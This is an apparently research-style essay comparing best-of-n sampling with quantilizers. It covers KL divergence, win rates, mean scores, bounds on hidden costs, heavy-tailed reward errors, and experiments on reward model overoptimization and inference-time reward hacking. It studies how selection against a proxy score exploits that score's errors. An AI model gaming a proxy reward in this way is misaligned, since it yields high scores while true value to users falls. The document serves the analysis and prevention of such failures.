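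At order 0, the divergence is log(1/p), where p is the total base probability of the outcomes the new rule can return. Best-of-n can return an outcome of any rank, so its divergence is 0, and the only quantilizer that matches it is the base distribution (q = 1). The q that matches best-of-100 therefore ranges from 100% to 1%, depending on the order.

Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, and that it is constant across the orders where it is finite only if the new distribution is the base conditioned on some event. For a continuous score and n above 1, best-of-n is not a conditioned distribution, so no quantilizer has the same Rényi divergence as best-of-n at every order. A single Rényi divergence of nonzero order determines all the density ratios only if we also know which rule produced the new distribution. Conditioning gives every outcome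 it can return the same ratio, which can be calculated from that divergence, whereas best-of-n spreads the ratios over a range.

Even a quantilizer's Rényi divergence varies with the order if the cut splits an outcome, because that outcome then has a lower ratio than the outcomes above it. For example, the 0.6-quantilizer on the fair coin splits tails, which therefore has a lower ratio than heads.

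The same logic applies to total variation, although it isn't a Rényi divergence. Total variation equals 1 minus the average of min(r, 1) over the base, so a ratio of 2 counts the same as a ratio of 100. For the quantilizer, this average is q. Best-of-100's very high ratios near the top count only as 1, which is why matching total variation gives such a large q. The mean and median ranks instead measure where the returned outcomes fall in the ranking.

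### Matches for scores with few levels

The conversions in the table are exact for continuous scores. For a language model, the KL formulas for both rules are upper bounds, so a q and n that make the formulas equal may give different actual divergences.

The error can be large for pass/fail scores. In the earlier example, a model solves a maths problem 5% of the time. We assume that tied answers share the available probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Best-of-20 then solves the problem 64.2% of the time and has a KL of 1.29 nats. The table's KL formula pairs it with a 12.9% quantilizer, which keeps all the correct answers and some of the wrong ones. This quantilizer solves the problem only 5/12.9 = 39% of the time and has a KL of 0.52 nats.

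A better choice is the q that gives the same pass rate. If w is the base pass rate,

q = w/(1 − (1−w)^n),

which is 0.05/0.642, or 7.8%. At this q, the quantilizer and best-of-20 are the same distribution, so every measure of distance agrees. Both rules keep the relative probabilities of answers with the same score, so when there are only two possible scores, the pass rate determines everything else.

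With three possible scores, an exact match is no longer possible in general. Beirami and colleagues plotted the distributions that best-of-n, a threshold rule and the exponential tilt produce from their three-outcome model, and found that they could be very different. For that model, the quantilizer with the same actual KL as best-of-2 has q = 0.761:

| Outcome | Base | Best-of-2 | Quantilizer with the same KL |
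|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Middle | 60% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| Best | 10% | 19.0% | 13.1% |

Compared with this quantilizer, best-of-2 returns both the best and the worst outcomes more often.

### Choosing at random from the top k of N draws

Best-of-n and the quantilizer are the two ends of a family of rules in which we draw n outcomes from the base distribution, rank them, and pick one of the top k at random. Best-of-n is the case k = 1. Engineers sometimes use a larger k to approximate a quantilizer, for example by drawing 100 answers and picking one of the top five at random.

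For a continuous score, the density ratio at rank u is

(N/k) × P(at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 draws rank above u).

The factor N appears because any of the N draws could have rank u. A draw with that rank is among the top k only if at most k − 1 others rank above it, and the rule then picks it with probability 1/k. When k = 1, the probability in the formula is the chance that all the other draws rank below u, which is u^(N−1), so the density ratio is N·u^(N−1), as for best-of-N.

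As N grows with k/N fixed at q, the share of the other draws that rank above u approaches 1 − u. If u is above 1 − q, that share is below q and the draw is almost certainly among the top k; otherwise, if u is below 1 − q, it almost certainly misses the top k. The density ratio therefore approaches the quantilizer's, which is 1/q for u above 1 − q and 0 for u below it.

When k is less than N, picking from a finite sample with these rules gives a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer they approximate, which has q = k/N and a KL of log(N/k). The density ratio of these rules is N/k times a probability, and that probability is below 1 for every outcome except one at the very top. The log of the ratio is therefore below log(N/k) for all other outcomes, and so is its average.

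All the rules in the next table have a maximum density ratio of 20. We calculated the KL values by integrating the log of the density ratio, using an approximation for the top-50-of-1,000 rule.

| Rule | KL in nats | q of the quantilizer with the same KL | Draws from below the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 2.05 | 12.9% | 36% |
| Top 2 of 40 | 2.32 | 9.8% | 26% |
| Top 5 of 100 | 2.58 | 7.6% | 17% |
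| Top 50 of 1,000 | 2.87 | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% quantilizer | 3.00 | 5.0% | 0% |

The KL approaches the quantilizer's value slowly. When q is small, the difference is about 0.9/√k nats, so halving it takes roughly four times as many draws.

The mean rank approaches its limit faster. On average, N draws divide the rank scale into N + 1 equal gaps, so the j-th best draw has a mean rank of 1 − j/(N+1). Averaging over the top k gives 1 − (k+1)/(2(N+1)), which is the mean rank of a quantilizer with

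q = (k+1)/(N+1).

The matching q is 5.9% for the top 5 of 100 and 5.1% for the top 50 of 1,000. With k = 1, it is 2/(N+1), the same as for best-of-N.

Truncation selection in an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best fraction T of a population of N. Picking one survivor at random is then an exact quantilizer relative to that population. If the population consists of independent draws from some distribution, the same procedure is a top-k-of-N rule relative to that distribution, with k = TN. Similarly, picking at random from the top 5% of 100 answers sampled from a language model gives a KL divergence from the model of at most 2.58 nats, compared with 3.00 for an exact quantilizer with q = 0.05.

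## At equal KL, do they reach the same score?

At equal KL divergence from the base distribution, best-of-n and a quantilizer usually reach different scores. For any continuous score, best-of-n has the higher win rate. It also has the higher average score if the score keeps rising among the very best outcomes, as a normally distributed score does. The quantilizer can have the higher average if the score jumps near the quantilizer's cutoff and is almost flat above it.

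### Win rates

The win rate is the probability that the returned outcome outscores an ordinary draw from the base, with ties counting half. For a continuous score it equals the mean rank, so it is 1 − q/2 for the quantilizer and n/(n+1) for best-of-n. Best-of-100 has a KL of 3.615 nats, which a quantilizer matches at q = 2.69%. The win rates are then

- quantilizer: 1 − 0.0269/2 = 0.9865;
- best-of-100: 100/101 = 0.9901.

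The quantilizer fails to win 1.35% of the time, and best-of-100 fails 0.99% of the time. For large n, the matching q is about e/n, so the quantilizer falls short of 1 by about e/(2n) and best-of-n by about 1/n. The quantilizer's shortfall therefore stays about e/2 (roughly 1.36) times as large as the KL grows.

Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate any rule can have at a given KL. They prefer win rate to average score because developers usually infer people's preferences from comparisons between answers. Comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much, so any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order fits the data equally well.

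The best rule for win rate is an exponential tilt of the rank, which multiplies each outcome's base probability by exp(c × rank) and rescales. A larger c gives a higher win rate and a higher KL:

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

KL = c × win rate − log((e^c − 1)/c).

We solved the second equation for c at several values of KL to get the last column of this table.

| KL in nats | Quantilizer | Best-of-n | Highest possible |
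|---|---|---|---|
| 0.193 (n = 2) | 58.8% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 0.636 (n = 4) | 73.5% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 1.835 (n = 16) | 92.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 3.615 (n = 100) | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The win-rate gap between best-of-n and the optimum is largest at n = 2, where Gui and colleagues put it at less than one percentage point, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. For large c, the tilt's win rate is about 1 − 1/c and its KL is about log c − 1, so it matches the KL of best-of-n at c = n × e^(1/n). This is only slightly more than n + 1, so the tilt's win rate is almost exactly n/(n+1), the win rate of best-of-n. At n = 100, the two differ by less than one in a million. These results support Gui and colleagues' description of best-of-n as "essentially optimal" on this measure.

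### Why a tilt is the best rule

A short calculation shows why no rule can beat a tilt. Let T be the tilt with constant c, so that its density ratio is exp(c × score)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any other rule,

KL(rule ‖ T) = KL(rule ‖ base) − c × (rule's mean score) + log Z.

The same equation holds for T itself, with 0 on the left. If the rule and T have the same KL from the base, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

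c × (T's mean score − rule's mean score) = KL(rule ‖ T).

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the rule is T. The tilt therefore has a higher mean score than any other rule with the same KL. Using the rank as the score gives the same result for win rate.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tilt is the unique optimum. The same algebra shows that if a rule's KL is no higher than the tilt's and its mean score is within ε of the tilt's, its divergence from the tilt is at most cε nats.

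### Win rates for a language model

Beirami and colleagues prove that, for a discrete base distribution, the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n+1). The win rate is lower than this bound because best-of-n and the base can return the same answer and tie. The gap is at most (n−1)/2 times the highest probability of any single answer, so it is negligible when all answers are rare. As n grows, the gap approaches half the base probability of the best answer. If a model gives its best answer 30% of the time, no rule can have a win rate above 85%.

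When a share w of draws pass a threshold rule, its win rate is exactly 1 − w/2, even if the base distribution is discrete. For a quantilizer that splits an outcome's probability, 1 − q/2 is only an upper bound.

Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with threshold rules on their three-outcome model, where the outcomes, from worst to best, have base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their win rates against an ordinary draw are 15%, 60% and 95%. A threshold that rejects only the worst outcome gives a win rate of 65% at a KL divergence of 0.357 nats. Best-of-3 gives a higher win rate, 68.3%, at a lower KL divergence, 0.315 nats.

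A quantilizer can split an outcome to match best-of-2's KL of 0.145 nats exactly. It then wins 61.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for best-of-2 and 63.2% for the optimal tilt. This order is the same as for continuous scores, and Beirami and colleagues also found it for a model whose outcomes are all very rare.

For pass/fail scores, the quantilizer, best-of-n and the tilt give the same distribution at the same KL if the quantilizer shares probability among tied answers in proportion to their base probabilities.

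### Average scores

A win rate doesn't measure the margin of each win. An outcome at rank 0.99 beats 99% of ordinary draws, so replacing it with the best outcome in a million adds less than one percentage point to the win rate, though it may raise the average score much more.

Here are the mean scores at 3.615 nats for two common distributions, the standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and the exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a much heavier upper tail.

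| Rule | Normal score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2.69% | 2.31 | 4.62 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 5.19 |
| Exponential tilt of the score | 2.69 | 6.48 |

For the normal score, we found these values as follows:

- **Quantilizer.** The top 2.69% begins 1.928 standard deviations above the mean. The average above a cutoff is the height of the bell curve there divided by the share above it, or 0.0622/0.0269 = 2.31.
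- **Best-of-100.** The mean has no simple formula. Integrating numerically gives 2.51.
- **Tilt.** Tilting by c moves the whole curve up by c without changing its shape, and the KL is c²/2. The mean is therefore √(2 × 3.615) = 2.69.

The exponential score has the same distribution as the lifetimes of the light bulbs in the derivation of the best-of-n formula:

- **Quantilizer.** A share q of bulbs lasts longer than log(1/q) years, which is 3.615 here. Old bulbs fail no faster than new ones, so the survivors last one more year on average, for a mean of 4.62.
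- **Best-of-100.** The winner is the last of 100 bulbs to fail. The first failure takes 1/100 of a year on average, the next another 1/99, and so on up to a full year for the last bulb. The sum is 5.19.
- **Tilt.** The result is another exponential distribution with a higher mean m, and its KL is m − 1 − log m. This equals 3.615 at m = 6.48.

Best-of-100 gets 93% of the largest possible gain over the base for the normal score but only 76% for the exponential one. The quantilizer gets 86% and 66%. The rank tilt has the best win rate of all, but its mean on the exponential score is only 5.19, the same as best-of-100 to two decimals. A method can therefore have a nearly optimal win rate and a mean score well below the maximum.

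The tilt gets its advantage from extremely rare outcomes. On the exponential score, one outcome in a million scores above 13.8. The tilt returns such an outcome 12% of the time, while best-of-100 returns one at most 0.01% of the time because it can't raise any probability more than a hundredfold.

We can also fix the mean score and compare the KL. To reach best-of-100's mean of 2.51 on the normal score, the tilt needs 3.14 nats and a quantilizer needs 4.15.

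On the exponential score, the quantilizer's gain over the base equals its KL exactly. The gain of best-of-n is about 0.58 more than its KL for large n, and the tilt's gain is log m more than its KL. At equal, large KL, best-of-n therefore scores about 0.58 higher than the quantilizer, and the tilt's lead over both grows as KL increases. The ratio between any two of the gains still approaches 1, because the differences between them grow more slowly than the KL.

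### A score that favours the quantilizer

Suppose the top 2.69% of outcomes score almost exactly 1 and the rest almost 0, with tiny differences that prevent ties. The 2.69% quantilizer always returns an outcome that scores about 1. Best-of-100 has the same KL but misses the top group with probability 0.9731^100, or 6.5%, so its average score is only 0.935. The quantilizer is the best possible rule here because conditioning on the top group is the lowest-KL way to guarantee an outcome from it.

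The result depends on where the jump is:

| Share of outcomes scoring about 1 | Quantilizer, q = 2.69% | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| 2.69% | 1.00 | 0.935 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The quantilizer has the higher average if the jump is more than about 2.5% from the top, and best-of-100 does if it is closer. We can build any other score from many small jumps at different ranks, so this also explains the normal and exponential results. Those two scores keep rising steeply within the top 2.5%, and best-of-100 gains more there, relative to the quantilizer, than it loses further down.

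A designer would therefore need to know roughly how scores are distributed near the top before choosing between the two rules. If many answers are about equally good and the rest are much worse, a quantilizer may get the higher average score. If the best answers differ greatly in score, best-of-n probably will.

### When best-of-n and the tilt converge

Developers have often found that best-of-n does as well as, or better than, reinforcement learning that directly maximizes the score for a given KL. Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that depends on two strong assumptions: that the model draws each of its m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the score of the answer is the sum of fixed scores for its tokens.

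Under these assumptions, only the proportions of the different tokens affect the score. The chance that a random answer has a given mix of tokens is roughly e^(−md), where d is the KL divergence of that mix from the model's token distribution. With N = e^(mδ) samples, best-of-N can therefore find mixes with d up to about δ, and it picks the highest-scoring one. The tilt with a KL of δ per token produces the same mix.

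As m grows, the two methods' mean scores per token converge, and the KL divergence between them, divided by m, goes to zero. Yang and colleagues tried a small case with three possible tokens, ten tokens per answer and N of about 3. The average token mix from best-of-N was already very close to the tilt's.

Dividing by m weakens the theorem, because the total divergence between the two methods can still grow with the length of the answer, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The number of samples also has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples, and a 1,000-token answer needs e^100, which is too many to draw.

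The two methods can also differ on short answers. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer has two tokens, and the best token has a base probability of 20%. Best-of-2 puts the best token first 33.4% of the time, and second just as often. If the two choices were still independent, as they are under the tilt, both tokens would be the best one 11.2% of the time, but under best-of-2 they are only 7.8% of the time.

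The same limit applies to a quantilizer with q = e^(−mδ). As answers get longer, the lowest score per token in the top fraction q approaches the tilt's mean score per token. Every answer the quantilizer returns scores at least this minimum, so its shortfall per token also approaches zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer best-of-n to a quantilizer.

Convergence can be slow. If each token adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score, the total is also normal, and longer answers at a fixed KL per token raise the total KL. At 10 nats, the mean total score is 4.47 standard deviations above the base mean for the tilt, 4.27 for best-of-60,000 and 4.14 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer gets 93% of the largest possible gain, up from 86% at 3.6 nats.

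*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* later relaxed the first assumption. It lets each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, which is closer to how language models write, and assumes the score is a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring parts of the text. The divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilt still goes to zero. Some scores, such as repetition penalties, are sums of this kind, but the score from a reward model that judges whether a whole argument makes sense generally isn't.

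According to the paper, when scores are continuous, the two methods agree exactly on a single choice only if the score is a constant plus a positive multiple of log(rank). The tilt then multiplies each base probability by a power of the rank, and with the right constant that power is n − 1, as in best-of-n. Such a score hardly varies among the top outcomes and falls steeply towards the bottom, unlike the exponential score, which climbs steeply at the top. If the outcomes are d equally likely words, a small divergence remains, about 0.16/d² nats at n = 10, or 0.000016 nats for 100 words.

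This may explain a result that Yang and colleagues found striking. They generated random base distributions and scores with more than 1,000 outcomes, and the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. One simple way to generate random scores is to take the logs of uniform random numbers, which gives almost exactly the shape for which the two methods agree. For the exponential score, the identity above gives a much larger divergence for best-of-100 of 0.846 × (6.48 − 5.19) = 1.10 nats.

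### A ceiling on the gain

Experiments with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n found that the score rises roughly with the square root of KL, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) recounts. Mroueh proved that this is a ceiling for every method, provided that the score's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution:

gain in mean score ≤ √(2σ² × KL).

The exact condition is that the log of the average of exp(λ × (score − mean)) is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, where the averages are over the base distribution. The number σ² plays the role of a variance. The bound follows from the fact that a rule's divergence from a tilt is never negative, which gives

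λ × gain ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 × KL)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives the bound.

For the standard normal score, σ² is 1 and the ceiling at 3.615 nats is 2.69, which the tilt reaches exactly. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot exceed this ceiling, and that only a base distribution with heavier tails could raise it. For somewhat heavier tails, including exponential ones, the ceiling has an extra term proportional to KL. For the exponential score, the ceiling is √(2 × 3.615) + 3.615 = 6.30, and the tilt gains 5.48.

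A quantilizer and a best-of-n sampler with the same KL have the same ceiling on their score, so we can't use the ceiling to determine which scores higher. A developer can use it to decide when to stop looking for a better method.

With still heavier tails, the mean score may have no ceiling at any positive KL, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. For example, the square of the exponential score exceeds s with probability e^(−√s). Suppose a rule follows the base 99.64% of the time and otherwise draws only from outcomes that score above one million. These outcomes have a base probability of e^(−1,000), so the KL is at most 0.0036 × 1,000 = 3.6 nats, but the mean score is above 3,600.

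At about the same KL, the mean score is 22.3 for the quantilizer and 28.5 for best-of-100, compared with 2 for the base. Neither rule can exploit the tail in this way, because each limits how much more likely any outcome can become. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for scores of this kind, the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, which here is (log n)². They also observe that common open-source reward models seem to have fairly light tails on ordinary prompts, so the normal example is probably a better guide to everyday use.

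### Equal numbers of draws

Best-of-n's advantage at equal KL comes at a price in computing. A threshold rule that keeps the top 2.69% needs 37 draws on average, while best-of-100 always needs 100. If both may use 100 draws on average, the threshold rule can keep only the top 1%, and the comparison reverses:

| Rule | Average draws | KL in nats | Win rate | Mean, normal score | Mean, exponential score |
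|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 5.19 |
| Threshold at top 2.69% | 37 | 3.62 | 98.7% | 2.31 | 4.62 |
| Threshold at top 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 99.5% | 2.67 | 5.61 |

A threshold rule needs only about 50 draws on average to match best-of-100's win rate, because it stops as soon as it finds a good enough outcome, while best-of-100 always draws 100 samples. Beirami and colleagues likewise note in their conclusion that best-of-n gives more score per nat of KL, but threshold sampling raises the score more for a given amount of computing.

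In practice, the threshold rule loses some of this advantage. Finding the right threshold for each question takes extra samples, and the number of draws is unpredictable. With a pass rate of 1%, about one question in 20 takes more than 300 draws. Best-of-100 can draw all its samples at once, so a user may get an answer sooner even though the total computation is the same. Beirami and colleagues leave open how best to balance score, KL and computation, and suggest that a mixture of the two methods might do better than either.

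## At equal KL, do they give the same protection when the score is wrong?

At equal KL divergence, a quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee against a faulty score than best-of-n does. For large n, its bound on harm the score misses is about e (2.72) times tighter than best-of-n's. Best-of-n can still get better results when the score's errors are mild. Bounding KL without also bounding the density ratio gives very little protection against rare disasters.

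### Taylor's cost bound

Suppose each outcome has a hidden cost, which is zero or positive and does not appear in the score. A q-quantilizer never makes an outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so

quantilizer's expected cost = sum of (quantilizer probability × cost) ≤ sum of (base probability/q × cost) = base's expected cost/q.

This result, due to Taylor, doesn't require the designer to know what the cost is or which outcomes cause it. Suppose one in 10,000 trades made by human traders does $10 million of damage to the market, for an expected cost of $1,000 per trade. A 5% quantilizer based on those traders has an expected cost of at most $20,000 per trade, and it reaches that limit only if every damaging trade is in the top 5% by score. If the damage is unrelated to the score, the expected cost stays at $1,000.

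Taylor also showed that no rule with this guarantee has a higher expected score. Carey gives a proof, which we can shorten. A rule has the guarantee only if its density ratio never exceeds 1/q. Otherwise, a cost that fell only on the outcomes with a higher ratio would grow by more than 1/q. Now let M be the score at the quantilizer's cutoff, and compare the quantilizer with any other rule that respects the limit:

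difference in mean score = sum of (quantilizer probability − other rule's probability) × (score − M).

Subtracting M doesn't change the sum, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Above the cutoff, the quantilizer gives every outcome the highest probability allowed, so both factors are positive or zero. Below the cutoff, it gives every outcome zero probability, so neither factor is positive. Every term is therefore at least zero, and the quantilizer's mean score is at least as high.

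### The weaker guarantee for best-of-n

Best-of-n has a density ratio of at most n, so the same argument limits its expected hidden cost to n times that of the base. In the trading example, the limit is $20,000 per trade for the 5% quantilizer and $53,000 for best-of-53, which has about the same KL. The gap is smaller when n is small. At n = 2, the best-of-n limit is 1.65 times that of the quantilizer with the same KL.

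There is a simple way to see where the extra risk comes from. Take the second-best of the n draws. For a continuous score, the winner is equally likely to have any rank above that runner-up, so best-of-n is a quantilizer whose cutoff is the runner-up's rank. Its q is therefore random, with density

n(n−1) × q × (1−q)^(n−2).

For best-of-100, q averages 1.98%, but in 26% of runs it is below 1%. The cost limit for each run is 1/q, and the average of 1/q is

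∫₀¹ n(n−1) × (1−q)^(n−2) dq = n.

The runs with an unusually tight cutoff account for much of this average.

A designer can combine the score and the hidden cost into one guarantee if both use the same unit. Take a normally distributed score with standard deviation 1, and suppose the base has an average hidden cost of 0.01. The worst case for each rule is then its mean score minus its largest possible expected cost:

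| Rule | Mean score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 2.69% | 2.31 | 0.37 | 1.94 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The first two rules have the same KL (3.615 nats), and the last two have the same limit on hidden cost. The quantilizer has the better guarantee in both comparisons. If the base's average cost were below about 0.003, best-of-100 would have a better guarantee than the 2.69% quantilizer, because its higher score would outweigh its extra risk.

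### How little a limit on KL guarantees

Suppose a designer knows only that a rule's KL from the base is 3.615 nats, perhaps because the rule is a retrained model. How likely could the rule make a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base? The lowest-KL way to raise an event's probability is again to scale the outcomes inside it by one factor and the rest by another. If the event's probability rises to 30.6%, then

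KL = 0.306 × log(0.306/0.000001) + 0.694 × log 0.694 = 3.87 − 0.25 = 3.62 nats.

The disaster could therefore happen about 31% of the time. The limits for the two selection rules are far lower:

| Base probability of the event | Quantilizer, q = 2.69% | Best-of-100 | Any rule with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0037% | 0.010% | 31% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000037% | 0.000010% | 20% |

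Making the event a thousand times rarer lowers the limits on its probability under the quantilizer and best-of-100 by a factor of about a thousand. The limit for an arbitrary rule falls only from 31% to 20%, because KL depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. To hold an arbitrary rule to 0.0037% on the one-in-a-million event, a designer would have to cap KL at about 0.0001 nats, which would rule out almost any useful selection.

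So the quantilizer and best-of-n differ much less from each other than either does from a rule for which we know only the KL.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL limit can keep a model useful when its proxy score is the true value plus an error. Their answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

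If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, as the square of the exponential score is, a rule can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL. Suppose a rule gives scores above one million a probability of one in 100,000 and otherwise follows the base. This adds about 10 to the mean with a KL of only 0.01 nats. Giving scores above 100 million a probability of one in 10 million adds the same amount with a KL of 0.001 nats. If the true value has light tails, its average hardly changes, since the rule almost always behaves like the base. The mean proxy score can therefore grow without limit while the true value is no better than without optimisation. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Their proof covers language models, because a model writes one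 token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text.

A quantilizer can't exploit rare outcomes in this way, but it can still fail to improve the true value. Kwa and colleagues also study threshold rules, which are quantilizers when the score is continuous. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Under these assumptions, the average true value returns to that of the base as the threshold rises. The proxy score is the sum of the true value and the error, so a huge score is almost certainly due to the error and gives no information about the true value.

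Best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random q that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so with heavy-tailed errors of this kind, its average true value also returns to the base's. A very small q or a very large n therefore gives little or no improvement over the base.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail falls off fast enough, the average true value grows without limit as the score threshold rises, provided the true value has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for the best rule under a KL penalty as the penalty weakens. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a case that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also works out. On average, half of any proxy score is then true value. At 3.615 nats, the average true value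 is 1.77 for best-of-100 and 1.63 for the quantilizer. With errors this mild, best-of-n keeps the advantage in score that it has when the score is perfect.

To find out which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores were approximately normal. When it scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the result was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring ones they found were so improbable that using one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the mean score by less than 0.03.

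This is reassuring about those two models. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the researchers measured the proxy score and not its difference from the true value. They do consider light-tailed scores a strong sign of light-tailed errors. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, and they say it seems to fail in practice. They also expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails, as many real-world quantities do. A designer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by using a bounded or light-tailed score, though a bounded score can still be wrong.

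### What the guarantees leave out

The strength of a cost bound depends on how harmful the base distribution is. If one in 20 base answers is harmful, the 2.69% quantilizer's bound on the chance of a harmful answer exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The proof also needs the hidden cost to be non-negative. Suppose half the outcomes have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden loss of 100, so that the base has an average of zero. If the harmful half happens to score higher, a 50% quantilizer always loses 100. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to cover this case. If no outcome has a hidden benefit above c, and the base's average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

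k/q + c × (1−q)/q.

With k = 0, c = 100 and q = 0.5, this gives exactly 100. The same limit holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, because the proof uses only the largest density ratio.

Carey shows that if hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only copying the base exactly gives any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base or always choosing the highest-scoring action, depending on the numbers. Quantilization is therefore the right response to the specific worry that an action might be much worse than it looks but not much better.

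Many methods that combine optimisation with imitation give no guarantee even in the favourable case. For example, an agent might choose the action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. If the range of actions is continuous, any single action has zero base probability, so the density ratio is infinite and the hidden cost has no limit.

### The 2022 experiments with an artificial judge

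Theory can bound the damage from a wrong score, but researchers need experiments to find out how wrong reward models are, and these would normally require a great many human judgments to measure the true objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

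The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL, two equations fitted the gold score's gain over the base:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d),

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. The α term describes the early improvement, and the β term describes the damage from selecting too hard. Larger proxies had smaller values of β.

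For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where its derivative is zero. It returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. If the gold score peaked at 5 nats, or about 400 samples, best-of-n would not fall below the base until 20 nats, or 1.3 billion samples. According to this equation, a developer who sets n too high will usually waste compute and lose some quality without ending up worse than the base. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at e², or 7.4, times the KL of the peak.

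A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at a given KL, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. This last result may depend on the training settings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton doubted KL as a common measure because reinforcement learning uses more of it than best-of-n. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They add that some changes to a model raise its KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's post from the same year also notes that equal amounts of KL can have different effects.

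The experiments used GPT-3 models and a gold reward model as the judge, so they could not detect errors that the gold model shared with its proxies or places where it disagreed with people. They also did not test a quantilizer.

### Newer work on tuning best-of-n

Later researchers have mostly tried to find the best n, or to change best-of-n so that a large n does less harm. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) do both in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They argue that as n grows, the average true score changes direction at most once, so a developer can search for a single best n.

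They state this for any bounded true score, which is too general. Suppose the true score is 1 for outcomes in the lower half of the proxy ranking, 0 from there up to rank 0.99, 1 from 0.99 to 0.9999, and 0 above that. The average true score under best-of-n is then

0.5^n + 0.9999^n − 0.99^n.

This is 0.51 at n = 1, 0.08 at n = 5, 0.94 at n = 500 and almost 0 at n = 100,000, so it falls, rises and then falls again. The claim does hold if the true score rises with proxy rank up to some point and then falls, which is a reasonable description of a reward model that is reliable except near the top.

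Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniform, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its mean score. This slightly improves the trade-off between score and KL, but not the worst case. With an average of 101 samples, Best-of-Poisson has a KL of 3.615 nats and a largest density ratio of 101, both practically the same as for best-of-100.

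Their tuning method, HedgeTune, uses a batch of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which the true score stops improving. In a first test, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The researchers set the true score equal to the proxy score except near the top of the ranking, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both improved and then got worse. The researchers also tried soft best-of-n, which favours higher scores without always picking the top one. When the two scores disagreed only on the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned version's true score was about 10% higher than that of ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

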